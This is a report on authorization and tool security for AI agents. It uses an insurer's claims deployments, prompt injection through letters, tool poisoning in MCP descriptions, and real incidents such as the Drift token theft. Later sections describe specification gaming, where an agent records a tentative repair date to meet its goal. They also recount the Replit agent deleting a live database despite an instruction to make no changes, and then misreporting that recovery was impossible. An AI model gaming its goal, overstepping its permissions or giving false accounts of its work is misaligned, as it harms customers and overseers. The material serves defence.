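When an agent uses a shared account, everyone who can talk to the agent can use it to do whatever that account allows. The user's improper gain is everything the account allows that the user's own permissions don't.

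Suppose a junior clerk at the insurer uses Deployment B to answer a letter about a dented car. The clerk is allowed to open 6,500 files: 6,000 motor claims files and 500 others, such as training notes. Deployment B is allowed to open 40,000 claims files, including those 6,000. The claim has 15 files, but two are medical reports that only senior handlers are allowed to read. The numbers in this example are invented.

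| Rule | Files the clerk can get through B |
|---|---|
| Shared account, *A* | 40,000 |
| Clerk's rights only, *U* | 6,500 |
| Clerk and agent, *U* ∩ *A* | 6,000 |
| Clerk, agent and task, *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* | 13 |

If the agent uses a shared account, the clerk can reach 34,000 files through the agent that the platform would block the clerk from opening directly. Even an innocent question such as "how do we usually settle injuries like this?" could bring a director's medical claim into the answer.

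The agent's own limit matters most when the user has broad permissions. A senior handler may approve payments of £20,000, but B only drafts letters, so *A* should contain no payments. Then B cannot pay anyone, whoever is using it, even if it makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction.

The task limit matters most when the request comes from an outsider. If an instruction planted in the letter makes B try to fetch another customer's file, a check on the clerk's rights will allow it, because B is still working for the clerk. The letter could expose up to 6,000 files under the clerk-and-agent rule, but only the 13 that belong to this claim if the task limit also applies.

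*T* is also the hardest set to write down. For B, *T* can be the claim open on the clerk's screen. For an agent asked to "sort out this complaint", the records it needs become clear only as it works. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when it starts work.

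They also ask whether a user who is allowed to see each piece of data is also allowed to see what an agent produces by combining them. The set rule checks one action at a time, so it would miss this problem. The clerk may be allowed to open each of 40 claims involving the same garage, but a summary of all 40 could amount to a fraud investigation that the clerk isn't supposed to know about.

### The confused deputy

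A confused deputy is a trusted system that someone with fewer rights induces to misuse its own greater rights. The person gets at *A* \ *U* without ever holding those permissions. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that agencies from five countries published in May 2026, explains the pattern with an imaginary company:

1. The company sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch.
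2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust whatever it does.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
4. Through the tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully written requests. The agent has the rights to change contracts and approve payments, so the attacker can now do both.
5. The logs show a trusted agent at work, so nobody notices for some time.

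The company presumably considered the tool low-risk because of what it could do by itself, and nobody had considered what it could get the agent to do. The payment system had a similar flaw, since it checked that the agent could approve payments but not where this request came from. If each request had carried the identity of whoever started it, the payment system could have rejected this one, because the tool had no right to approve anything.

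In another example from the guidance, which involves no break-in, an agent that installs software updates can write to any part of the company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of who entered the network. In the guidance, the employee is malicious, but a helpful one trying to free disk space could cause the same loss.

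Both examples are invented, so they illustrate how the failure works but aren't evidence of how often it happens. The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 were a real case of a related failure, in which the attackers didn't have to persuade an agent of anything.

### Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift thefts

Someone who steals an agent's token can often use it directly, bypassing the agent's instructions, filters and approval steps. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a system accepts from whoever presents them, without requiring a password.

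Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites so visitors can contact them. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many of them keep sales records and support cases. The tokens used OAuth, a standard for giving software access to an account without sharing its password.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* and Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's notice about the thefts, give these dates:

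- **March to June 2025:** an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, and downloaded code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.
- **8 to 18 August:** the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
- **9 August:** the attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that had a connection to Drift.
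- **20 August:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce.
- **5 September:** Salesloft took Drift offline. It returned on 16 September.

Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September but doesn't explain how the attacker first got into the GitHub account.

The number of victims is less certain than the dates, though "hundreds" is well supported. Google's notice mentions only "numerous" Salesforce accounts, but Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company and one of the victims, put the number in the hundreds. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September.

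The AI played no known part in the attack, as none of these notices describes a prompt injection or a wrong decision by the chatbot. The attacker presented valid tokens to Salesforce, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. A connected calendar program with no AI would have been just as exposed. The chatbot matters because it was the reason the tokens existed, and companies that add agents create many more such connections.

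Cloudflare's report on the attack shows what an attacker could do with one token. The attacker first got into Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it, and reconstructed the events from the remaining logs.

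Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. A chatbot with that job probably needs to create enquiries but not read every support case, so the token allowed far more than *T*. The cases also contained other credentials, because customers sometimes paste them in when they ask for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

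The insurer's Deployment C is exposed in the same way. Its engineers could write perfect instructions for C and still have the claims database stolen if they left C's token in a configuration file that a thief could read.

### Separate identities for agents

Microsoft has gone furthest in giving agents their own accounts instead of relying on user accounts. In its Entra system, which manages sign-ins, an agent identity has its own permissions but no password or key. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials and gets tokens for every agent made from it. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* dates the general release to 1 May 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, by 30 November every new agent built in Copilot Studio received such an identity, and companies could not opt out.

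The blueprint makes many agents easier to manage but also links them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that an attacker who gets a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any of its agents. If the insurer made B's successor and a holiday-booking agent from one blueprint, credentials leaked through the booking agent could give an attacker access to the claims files. Agents with very different rights should therefore have different blueprints.

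Some agents can also have a user account, with a mailbox, a calendar and access to Teams channels. In November 2026, Microsoft described Copilot Studio agents that have a profile in the staff directory and a place on the organisation chart. In its documentation, Microsoft advises companies to create these accounts only for agents that must use systems built for human users.

That advice makes sense because, as Microsoft describes it, access on behalf of a user lasts for one request, while access through an agent's own user account persists and accumulates. People share files with a colleague for one project and forget about it, and they will presumably do the same with an agent that has a name and a mailbox. After a year, the agent may have access to folders from a dozen teams, and if it does not check the rights of whoever asks, any of those teams could use it to reach the others' files.

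The accounts also make the logs harder to interpret. One of Microsoft's activity logs records requests from an agent identity as coming from an application, and requests from an agent's user account as coming from a user. To find out which "users" are agents, an administrator has to compare the entries with a separate sign-in log. The insurer should practise this comparison once before an incident, using a test agent and one dummy claim.

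### Short-lived tokens and checks at each action

A token that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that works for a year. In *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), Kurtz and Krawiecka go further with the principle of zero standing privilege, under which an agent has no access while idle, receives it for one task, and loses it when the task ends.

But short token lifetimes offer only limited protection. The theft from Cloudflare took under four minutes, so a token that expired after an hour would still have allowed it. A short-lived token also often comes with a refresh token, which is used to obtain new ones. The Drift attacker stole refresh tokens as well, according to The Hacker News. The insurer would have to protect refresh tokens separately, or bind each token to the program that received it so that a copy is useless elsewhere. NIST names an existing standard for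 such binding, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. A simpler defence is to accept C's token only from the internet addresses of the insurer's own servers. Cloudflare recommends restrictions like this for all outside connections.

A token can also remain valid after the reason for issuing it has gone. Suppose C receives permission at 9 a.m. to book a repair, and at noon an investigator freezes the claim for suspected fraud. If C checks its permission only once, it will still book the repair at 3 p.m. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate warns about such stored decisions and recommends that a central service check permission at every request.

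These checks take time and make C somewhat less reliable, because C stops if the central service fails. Short-lived tokens also add work, since a garage may take two days to answer and C then needs a fresh token for the reply. For a few hundred bookings a day, this is a modest burden. The insurer controls C's code, so it can make all of these changes now. What it can do for B depends on what the platform offers.

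Software should make most of these checks. NIST warns that people who constantly receive access requests begin to click "allow" without thinking, and such approvals provide neither control nor a useful record.

### Owners and a register

An agent that runs on its own identity will keep running after everyone who understood it has left. Microsoft therefore lets companies name an owner and a sponsor for each agent. For published agents, the sponsor typically comes from the team that uses the agent, which makes sense because that team will notice when it is no longer needed. In August 2026 Microsoft began allowing several owners per Copilot agent, as itelio's *M365 Copilot Agent now support multiple users* explains. Two owners in the same small team may still leave in the same month, so the insurer's checklist for departing staff should include a search for any agents they own.

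A register lists every agent with its owner, permissions and purpose. Entra already shows much of this in one place, including each agent's sign-in logs. Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for overseeing agents from several vendors, had more than 50 million registered agents by Microsoft's count (2026) in November, six months after launch. That count doesn't show how many of the agents anyone has reviewed.

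The register can't protect the insurer from agents that aren't on it. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. If such an agent runs on an employee's own computer and account, the insurer's systems can't distinguish it from the employee. The joint guidance recommends comparing the register with the agents that are running and refusing access to any unlisted ones. This works for agents that have their own identity, but not for one that uses a clerk's password.

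### Limits that tighten as risk rises

Conditional Access, an Entra feature that allows or refuses sign-ins according to rules, now covers agents. In October 2026, Abdo announced further measures to contain agent risk in Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription (*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, 2026). *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that the new controls give each agent a risk score and reduce its access as the score rises. Some of the controls need an E7 licence. The insurer should get Microsoft to confirm in writing which controls are on general release and which its licence covers before relying on any of them.

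The idea is good because software can react within minutes, whereas Cloudflare did not hear of its loss for six days. It would probably help most against clumsy misuse. The Drift attacker looked up Cloudflare's usage limits three days before the bulk export, apparently to avoid attention, and the purchasing agent in the joint guidance would have looked normal throughout. A score can also rise for innocent reasons. On the morning after a hailstorm, B might receive ten times its usual number of requests, and the insurer would not want it to lose access to the claims files.

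### What NIST has proposed

Booth and colleagues' February 2026 concept paper describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would show how companies can use products already on the market to apply existing identity standards to agents. The planned subjects include telling agents from people, linking an agent's actions to the person it acts for, and tracking where its input came from. Tracking input could eventually help a system detect that a request came from a claimant's letter.

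The proposal has two gaps that matter to the insurer. It excludes systems that only retrieve text and answer from it, so it may not cover B. It also would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources, such as one a garage might use to answer C.

The paper is a draft that asks the public questions, and it sets no requirements for companies to comply with. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of those comments and still invites more. The project hasn't yet produced its planned practice guide.

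| Remedy | Available in December 2026 | Proposed or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | Entra agent identities; user accounts for some Copilot Studio agents | How to recognise agents from other companies |
| Short-lived tokens | OAuth, and tokens bound to one program | A standard way to narrow rights as one agent passes work to another |
| Checks at each action | Possible in custom agents; varies by platform | How to judge data that an agent has combined |
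| Owners and a register | Entra and Agent 365 | How to find agents that run on staff accounts |
| Risk-based limits | Conditional Access for agents, with the right licence | Which of the controls announced in October are on general release |

The insurer doesn't have to wait for NIST. B should act with the rights of the handler using it, and only on the claim that is open. C needs its own identity, because no handler is present when a garage replies. That identity should be able to read the vehicle and contact details of approved repairs, send messages to listed garages and write one date field. Each booking in the log should also include the name of the handler who approved the repair, so that an investigator can trace it to a person.

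## What outside tools and connectors add

Deployment C's permissions limit which of the insurer's records it can open. But to book a repair, it also depends on software and text from other organisations, and every tool it calls sends data out and brings text back.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a network of garages runs an MCP server with a booking tool, and C has to book a repair for a dented car. The garage network is invented, but MCP tool calls follow these steps:

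1. **Reading the description.** The server sends a list of its tools, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. C's software adds the list to the model's input.
2. **Choosing the tool.** The model compares the task with the descriptions and names the booking tool.
3. **Filling in the inputs.** The model writes the registration number, the damage, a phone number and a preferred date.
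4. **Sending the request.** C's software sends these details to the server, and the garage reserves a place.
5. **Taking the result back.** The server returns a date or a message, which C's software adds to the model's input.

Hostile text can come in at steps 1 and 5. People easily overlook step 1 because a tool description looks like documentation. Planting instructions in a description is called tool poisoning. The description is in the model's input even if the agent never calls the tool, so an unused connector can still affect how the agent uses the others. A description can also mislead without containing any instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a garage network might win more of the insurer's bookings simply by describing its tool as the fastest.

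Data leaves at step 4, but the model decides at step 3 how much to send. If the booking form has a "notes" field, the model may copy in the customer's account of the accident, including a back injury. The garage then has medical information it didn't need, even though there was no attack.

Step 4 is also where C's actions have effects outside the insurer. The garage may turn away another customer or order a door panel because of the booking. The insurer can correct its own claim record afterwards, but it needs the garage's help to undo the booking.

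### How the kinds of tool differ

| Tool | What can leave | Who can write the text that comes back | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | The inputs to each call, and sometimes local files | The server's operator, and anyone whose text it passes on | Whatever its tools allow |
| Web access | Search terms, page addresses and form entries | Anyone with a website | Little if it only reads pages, more if it can submit forms |
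| Email | Any text or attachment, to any address | Anyone who knows the agent's address | Whatever recipients do in response |
| Code execution | Anything the program can read, if it has a network connection | The authors of the files and packages it loads | Anything its surroundings permit |

The risk of an MCP server depends partly on where it runs. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) points out that when a company installs a server on its own computers, the code runs with the user's credentials, files and network access. A hosted server runs on its operator's computers and can't open the company's local files, but the operator receives the inputs to every call.

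Code execution is the hardest type of tool use to check in advance. A checking program can easily confirm that a booking request contains a valid date and a known garage. If the agent asks to run 40 lines of code, the checker has to work out what the code will do, and the code may load a package that nobody has examined. Controls on code execution therefore mostly limit what the code can access.

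### How one connector changes Deployment B

Deployment B reads claims files and drafts replies inside one platform. An administrator might add a weather connector so that B can check for a storm on the date of a roof claim. Although the connector is read-only, it would make B an externally connected agent, because B could then call a tool outside its platform.

Until the connector was added, a handler saw everything B wrote before it went to an outsider. Now B queries the weather service before drafting anything, and the handler reviews only the draft. If an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter made B add a policy number to the query, the number would reach the weather service before the handler reviewed anything. B already had access to private data and untrusted text, and the connector adds the outbound channel that data theft also requires.

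The danger also depends on who receives the query. The weather service would get the policy number, but the claimant who planted the instruction probably couldn't read the service's logs. A connector that can open any web address could send the number straight to the claimant. Adding either connector is a reason to review B again. The weather connector might pass review in an hour if its software accepts only a postcode and a date.

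### What can go wrong with a tool's supplier

An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a real tool's, which the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance calls squatting. A tool that is harmless when a company adopts it can also become harmful in a later update.

In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported a case that combined the two. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Someone unconnected with it published postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through Postmark. The first 15 versions worked normally, but the next one sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. The publisher later withdrew the package from the public catalogue, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

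The agents' models worked correctly, calling the intended tool with the right inputs and receiving confirmation that the email had gone out. The theft happened in the tool's own code, so training a model to resist planted instructions would not have prevented it. A company could have avoided the hidden copies by staying on an earlier version, or avoided installing the package at all by checking the publisher's identity.

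A hosted connector serves many companies from the same computers and has to keep their data apart. Asana, which makes project-planning software, opened an MCP server in May 2025 and took it offline in June after finding a fault that could have exposed one customer's data to users at another. Asana said about 1,000 customers were affected. The fault was on Asana's side, so customers could only have limited the damage by connecting accounts with access to fewer projects.

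A tool may also contain packages from other developers, called dependencies, and an attacker who compromises one of them gets into every tool that uses it. A malicious package entered a cryptocurrency-trading agent through a code change that an AI model had helped write, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026). Even if a company keeps a tool at one version, its dependencies can change if the tool's installer fetches the newest version of each.

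### What surveys of public MCP servers have found

Kraishan collected every entry in the public MCP registry in August 2026, which came to 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Code was available for 14,353 of the servers, and a scanner searched it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, without running any of the servers.

Such scanners raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked a sample by hand and corrected the results. For example, the scanner marked 1,373 servers as open to the network without proper protection. Kraishan checked 42 findings of this kind, and 30 were real. Multiplying 1,373 by 30/42 gives about 981 servers, or 6.8% of those scanned.

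| Weakness | Servers the scanner marked | Share of 14,353 | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper protection | 1,373 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Input that could run as a command | 152 | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| A caller's token passed on to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Instructions hidden in a tool description | 0 | 0% | No cases to check |

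After correction, about 7.6% of the servers had a serious weakness. One person did all the checking. The scanner could not detect disguised instructions, so the count of zero for tool poisoning covers only obvious cases. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues (2025) found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Hasan and colleagues used different servers and detection methods, so the drop from 5.5% to zero doesn't show that tool poisoning has disappeared.

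The findings on updates matter more to a company that reviews a tool once and then leaves it connected. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 41%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed but the names stayed the same. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared.

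Of the 8,900 servers, 370 (4.2%) kept their names in the registry, but their entries began pointing to a different host. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves, but MCP doesn't notify users who have already installed a server, so they can't tell a routine move from a takeover. If a company had picked ten of the 8,900 at random, the chance that at least one had changed hosts would be about 35% (1 − 0.958^10). A careful company wouldn't pick at random, but it would still need a way to detect a change of host.

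The registry also doesn't record the tools each server offers, so a booking tool could add a field for date of birth without any change to the server's registry entry. The true rate of change is therefore probably higher than these figures.

Popularity is a poor guide to safety. Kraishan measured it by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Before correction for false alarms, 7.5% of servers in the most popular tenth had serious findings. The rate was highest, at 18.6%, in the second least popular tenth, and it rose and fell in between. Silent changes were a better warning sign, since servers that had made one had about three times the odds of a serious finding.

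Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers running on the internet in July 2026. Padilla examined 414 of 640 confirmed servers and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Almost 92% of the examined servers did not use OAuth to control access, although some may have used another method, such as a fixed key. Within three days, 42% of the confirmed servers had disappeared. If C relied on a server that disappeared, its bookings could stop over a weekend.

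Both surveys include many hobby projects and experiments. The typical server in Kraishan's survey had one star, and *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. The figures therefore describe the risk of taking a tool from a public catalogue without checking it, and the insurer can't use them to judge how safe a connector from an established supplier is.

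### The AI tool in the Binance theft

A company's own AI tools can also help an attacker who has already broken in. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives this account of the AI tool's part, based on Binance's incident report:

- **What came in:** the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, through malware in a fake job test.
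- **What the tool could reach:** on 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **Where the money left:** nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets.
- **What changed afterwards:** by 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

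This account does not explain how the attackers used the tool. They may have given it instructions as if they were the engineer, or used credentials it held. It is also unclear whether the tool used MCP, so the theft is not evidence about MCP's safety.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were a tampered developer tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, which this argument does little to promote.

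Segal's point is a reason to ask who inside the insurer can give C instructions. If an engineer can start C, change its instructions or add a tool from a laptop, anyone who takes over that laptop can do the same. Changes to C should take effect only after a second engineer approves them from a different computer. Segal also recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards) and never on a work computer.

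### Controls outside the model

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that companies should enforce security with fixed rules in software outside the model, because a planted instruction can override anything a developer tells the model. Such rules apply however persuasive the planted text is. AWS sells products that enforce them, but test results support the argument, since even the most resistant models sometimes follow planted text.

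#### Approved tools with fixed versions

C needs only one tool for each of its three permissions: reading approved repairs, messaging garages and entering dates. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to keep a list of approved tools and versions and to check them regularly. C's software should give the model only the tools on that list. The insurer's engineers can also write the tool descriptions, so no supplier's wording enters the model's input at step 1.

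If a package runs on the insurer's computers, the engineers can keep their own copies of it and its dependencies and record each file's digest, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. They can't keep a copy of a hosted server, but Kraishan recommends recording the host and alerting the user if it changes, and C's software can do the same with the list of tools. This would catch a move to a new host or a new "date of birth" field, but not a server that starts copying bookings to a third party while its description stays the same.

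Keeping a tool at a fixed version also delays security repairs. If a supplier repairs a serious flaw, C keeps the flaw until an engineer has read and approved the new version. On a business platform, the vendor does this work for its own tools. With C, the insurer needs a named engineer and a deadline, perhaps two working days for urgent repairs.

#### A gateway that checks each call

A gateway is software that every tool call must pass through, where the company can set rules to allow or refuse calls. Without one, a company with 10 agents and 20 tools could have to configure 200 combinations separately. AWS says its gateway can check the individual inputs to a call as well as which tool the agent is calling.

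For a message to a garage, C's gateway could require that:

- a handler has approved a repair on this claim
- the garage is the one assigned to it
- C has sent no more than three messages about the claim that day.

The gateway can also write outgoing messages for the model. The model supplies only a claim number, and the gateway fills in a standard message with the vehicle and contact details from the claim record. Because the model doesn't write any text that leaves the insurer, it can't include the customer's back injury by mistake or because of a planted instruction. However, C can no longer explain an unusual repair in its own words, so a handler has to write those messages.

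A platform vendor normally runs equivalent checks and keeps them working. For C, the insurer has to write the rules, test them whenever a form changes and repair the gateway when it fails. C should stop if the gateway is down, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the checks by making the gateway fail.

#### Limits on destinations

A gateway protects C only if C cannot go around it, so the engineers should configure the network to let C's servers connect only to the gateway and the model provider. The gateway holds the list of garages. For email, the list needs full addresses, because allowing every address at a large email provider would let in anyone who opens an account there.

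The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests human approval before an agent sends data out of the network. Approving every booking would defeat C's purpose, but an employee can approve each new destination once. If a garage writes that its address has changed, the employee should phone the number already on file, because an attacker could send the same message.

Suppose the insurer works with 300 garages and 5 of them change an address each month. Five phone calls are little work, but someone has to make them promptly or bookings will go to addresses no longer in use. On a platform, the vendor would maintain the network limits, though the insurer might still have to keep the list of garages. Neither arrangement stops a dishonest garage on the list from misusing the details it receives.

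#### Isolated execution

Garages send photographs and estimates as attachments, and a harmful file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. C can open each attachment in a separate virtual machine that has no credentials and no network connection, then delete the machine. AWS also uses small virtual machines to isolate agents from one another.

In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support agent. Because that agent is poorly isolated from the others, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. C also does scheduling, so it should not share a machine or an account with any agent that pays claims. Its logs should be kept on a separate system that C cannot edit, to protect them from an attacker and preserve them when a virtual machine is deleted.

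A vendor would build these machines and install their security updates. If the insurer does this itself, it has another set of computers to maintain. It can reduce the work by leaving out what C doesn't need. C's work doesn't require writing and running its own programs, so the engineers should not give it a code tool.

#### Separate agents for reading and acting

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In C, the reader would be the model without tools that interprets garages' messages, and the actuator would enter the date without seeing the message. Each would have its own account, so someone who took over the reader would not gain permission to change a claim.

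Separating the reader from the actuator fails if the reader can pass on free text. A summary such as "the garage asks us to use a new address" could carry an attacker's request to the actuator in the reader's words. The software between them should accept only a date, "no date available" or "ask a person".

Each role needs its own tests. A platform vendor may already separate reading from acting, but the insurer would have to ask, because the settings may not show it.

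### What the insurer can buy and what it has to do itself

The insurer can build C itself and still rent some of these controls, since AWS and other cloud providers offer gateways, agent identities and isolated machines as services.

| Control | A cloud provider can supply | The insurer still has to |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | A catalogue and a place to store fixed versions | Choose the tools and review updates |
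| Gateway | The software, and staff who keep it running | Write the rules for claims and garages |
| Destination limits | Network settings | Confirm each garage's address |
| Isolation | Virtual machines and their security updates | Decide what C may open or run |
| Reading and acting | Separate identities | Design the answers that pass between the two |

The insurer can't hand over the tasks in the right-hand column by renting more services, because the cloud provider cannot know which garage a handler assigned to a claim. AWS expects AI agents to eventually take over some of the control of other agents. A supervising agent could judge unusual cases better than a fixed rule, but an attacker might also be able to manipulate it, and C's bookings are simple enough for fixed rules.

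If the engineers have only a week, they should start with the destination limits and let the gateway fill in the messages. Both protect against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. They can then set up a test garage whose replies ask for another customer's details, and check the logs to see which control stopped the request. If the model's refusal was the only thing that stopped it, the outside controls still need work.

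## When an agent acts unattended

The gateway in front of Deployment C can make sure that C messages the right garage about an approved repair, but not that C interprets the reply correctly. C works at night and at weekends, and nobody approves its bookings, so an ordinary mistake can reach a customer before any employee sees it.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can misread an instruction that seemed clear to the person who wrote it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to close the flood claims settled in March, meaning the ones the insurer has paid. In the claims system, "settled" means both sides have agreed an amount, so the agent also closes 40 claims whose customers are still waiting for their money. A new employee could make the same mistake, but would probably ask after a few claims why there were no payments on them.

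An agent can also take a shortcut that meets its goal as written, which researchers call specification gaming. Suppose C's written goal is to keep down the number of claims without a repair date. If a garage replies that it can "probably" fit a car in on the 14th, C may enter the 14th as the repair date. The claim then no longer counts as missing a date, but the customer has no booking.

Some errors cause more harm as later steps rely on them. A garage writes on Tuesday that it can take a car "on Thursday", meaning Thursday of next week. C enters Thursday of this week, which passes the check that the date is a working day within the next month. The claims system texts that date to the customer, and another program orders a hire car for that day. Both steps match the recorded date, so no check on them would find the error. The insurer then has to rearrange the hire car as well as the repair,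 and the customer loses a day's work.

### The sum for a 20-step task

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability that it completes *n* steps without an error is *p*^*n*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task without an error about 82% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
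|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Errors, like attack attempts, are rarely independent. C might handle 99 garages perfectly but get every step wrong with one whose messages are in an unusual format. Its average accuracy would still be 99% per step, but 99% of tasks would run without error, instead of the 82% expected if errors were independent. This would be better for most customers but much worse for those who use the hundredth garage.

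An early error can also cause errors in later steps. If each step is 99% reliable when it starts from correct information, 82% of tasks are still completed without an error, but the other 18% turn out worse.

Checks between steps considerably reduce the errors left in the result. If checks correct 80% of errors as they happen, effective reliability rises from 99% to 99.8% per step, and about 96% of 20-step tasks finish without an error. For C, a simple check is to send the full date back to the garage ("Thursday 17 December") and wait for a yes before entering it.

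### Why reversibility matters more than the average

Suppose one agent makes an error in 18% of its tasks, and each error costs £5 to fix. Another makes an error in one task in a thousand, but that error destroys records that cost £20,000 to rebuild. Over 1,000 tasks, the first agent's errors cost £900 and the second agent's cost £20,000, so a buyer who compared only their success rates would choose the agent whose errors cost more.

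The best-known case of an agent damaging a company's live data happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with the coding agent of the software company Replit, and described the events publicly as they happened:

- **What came in:** no attack, only Lemkin's own requests, including an instruction to make no more changes without permission.
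- **What the agent could reach:** SaaStr's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.
- **Where data left:** nowhere, because the agent deleted the records instead of sending them out.
- **What changed afterwards:** Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation of test databases from live ones.

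The agent had been instructed to make no changes, but it still had permission to delete. A read-only account would have prevented it from deleting anything. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. A company should therefore run a test restore to find out what it can recover, rather than rely on the agent's answer.

Actions can also become harder or impossible to reverse over time. The insurer can cancel a repair booking on the day C makes it, but not after the garage has taken the door off. A wrong entry in a claim is easy to correct until a handler bases a letter on it. When an agent works unattended over a weekend, the time for reversing an action can pass before anyone is there to do it.

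### Agents that an email can start

With a chat assistant, nothing happens until an employee types a request. An event-triggered agent starts when something changes in another system, such as an email arriving or a new row appearing in a database. For C, a run would go like this:

1. A garage's email arrives in C's mailbox.
2. The platform compares it with the trigger rules that the engineers wrote and finds a match.
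3. The platform starts C with its standing instructions and adds the email to the input.
4. C reads the claim, interprets the email and enters a date.
5. C stops, and the next email starts it again.

Staufer and colleagues, who indexed 30 agents from public documents, distinguish between designing an agent on an enterprise platform and running it. They rate both stages on a five-level scale of autonomy, from a user who directs everything to a user who only observes. During design, a person sets the triggers, actions and limits by hand, so autonomy is at its lowest level. Once deployed, the agents often run at the upper three levels. The researchers found six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, whose agents can start from an event and finish without human involvement.

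These findings are based on what the products allow, so they don't measure how many companies run agents this way. They do suggest that agents tend to get close attention during testing and much less once they are running. The engineers may spend three weeks testing C against messages they thought of, and then leave it to handle all the others unattended.

Approval settings can also weaken when an agent moves from design to use. In HubSpot's Breeze, actions require approval by default when someone creates an agent, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. A company that tested Breeze by typing requests would see approval prompts that its live agent might never show.

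Event triggers also let outsiders decide how often an agent runs. After a hailstorm, 400 emails could start 400 runs in an hour. Two automatic systems can trigger each other in a loop. If C messages a garage and the garage's mailbox sends an automatic acknowledgement, that reply starts C again, and C may send another message. The gateway's limit of three messages per claim per day would end this loop, but C should also ignore automatic replies and stop for the day after an unusually high number of runs.

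### What Claude did on real websites

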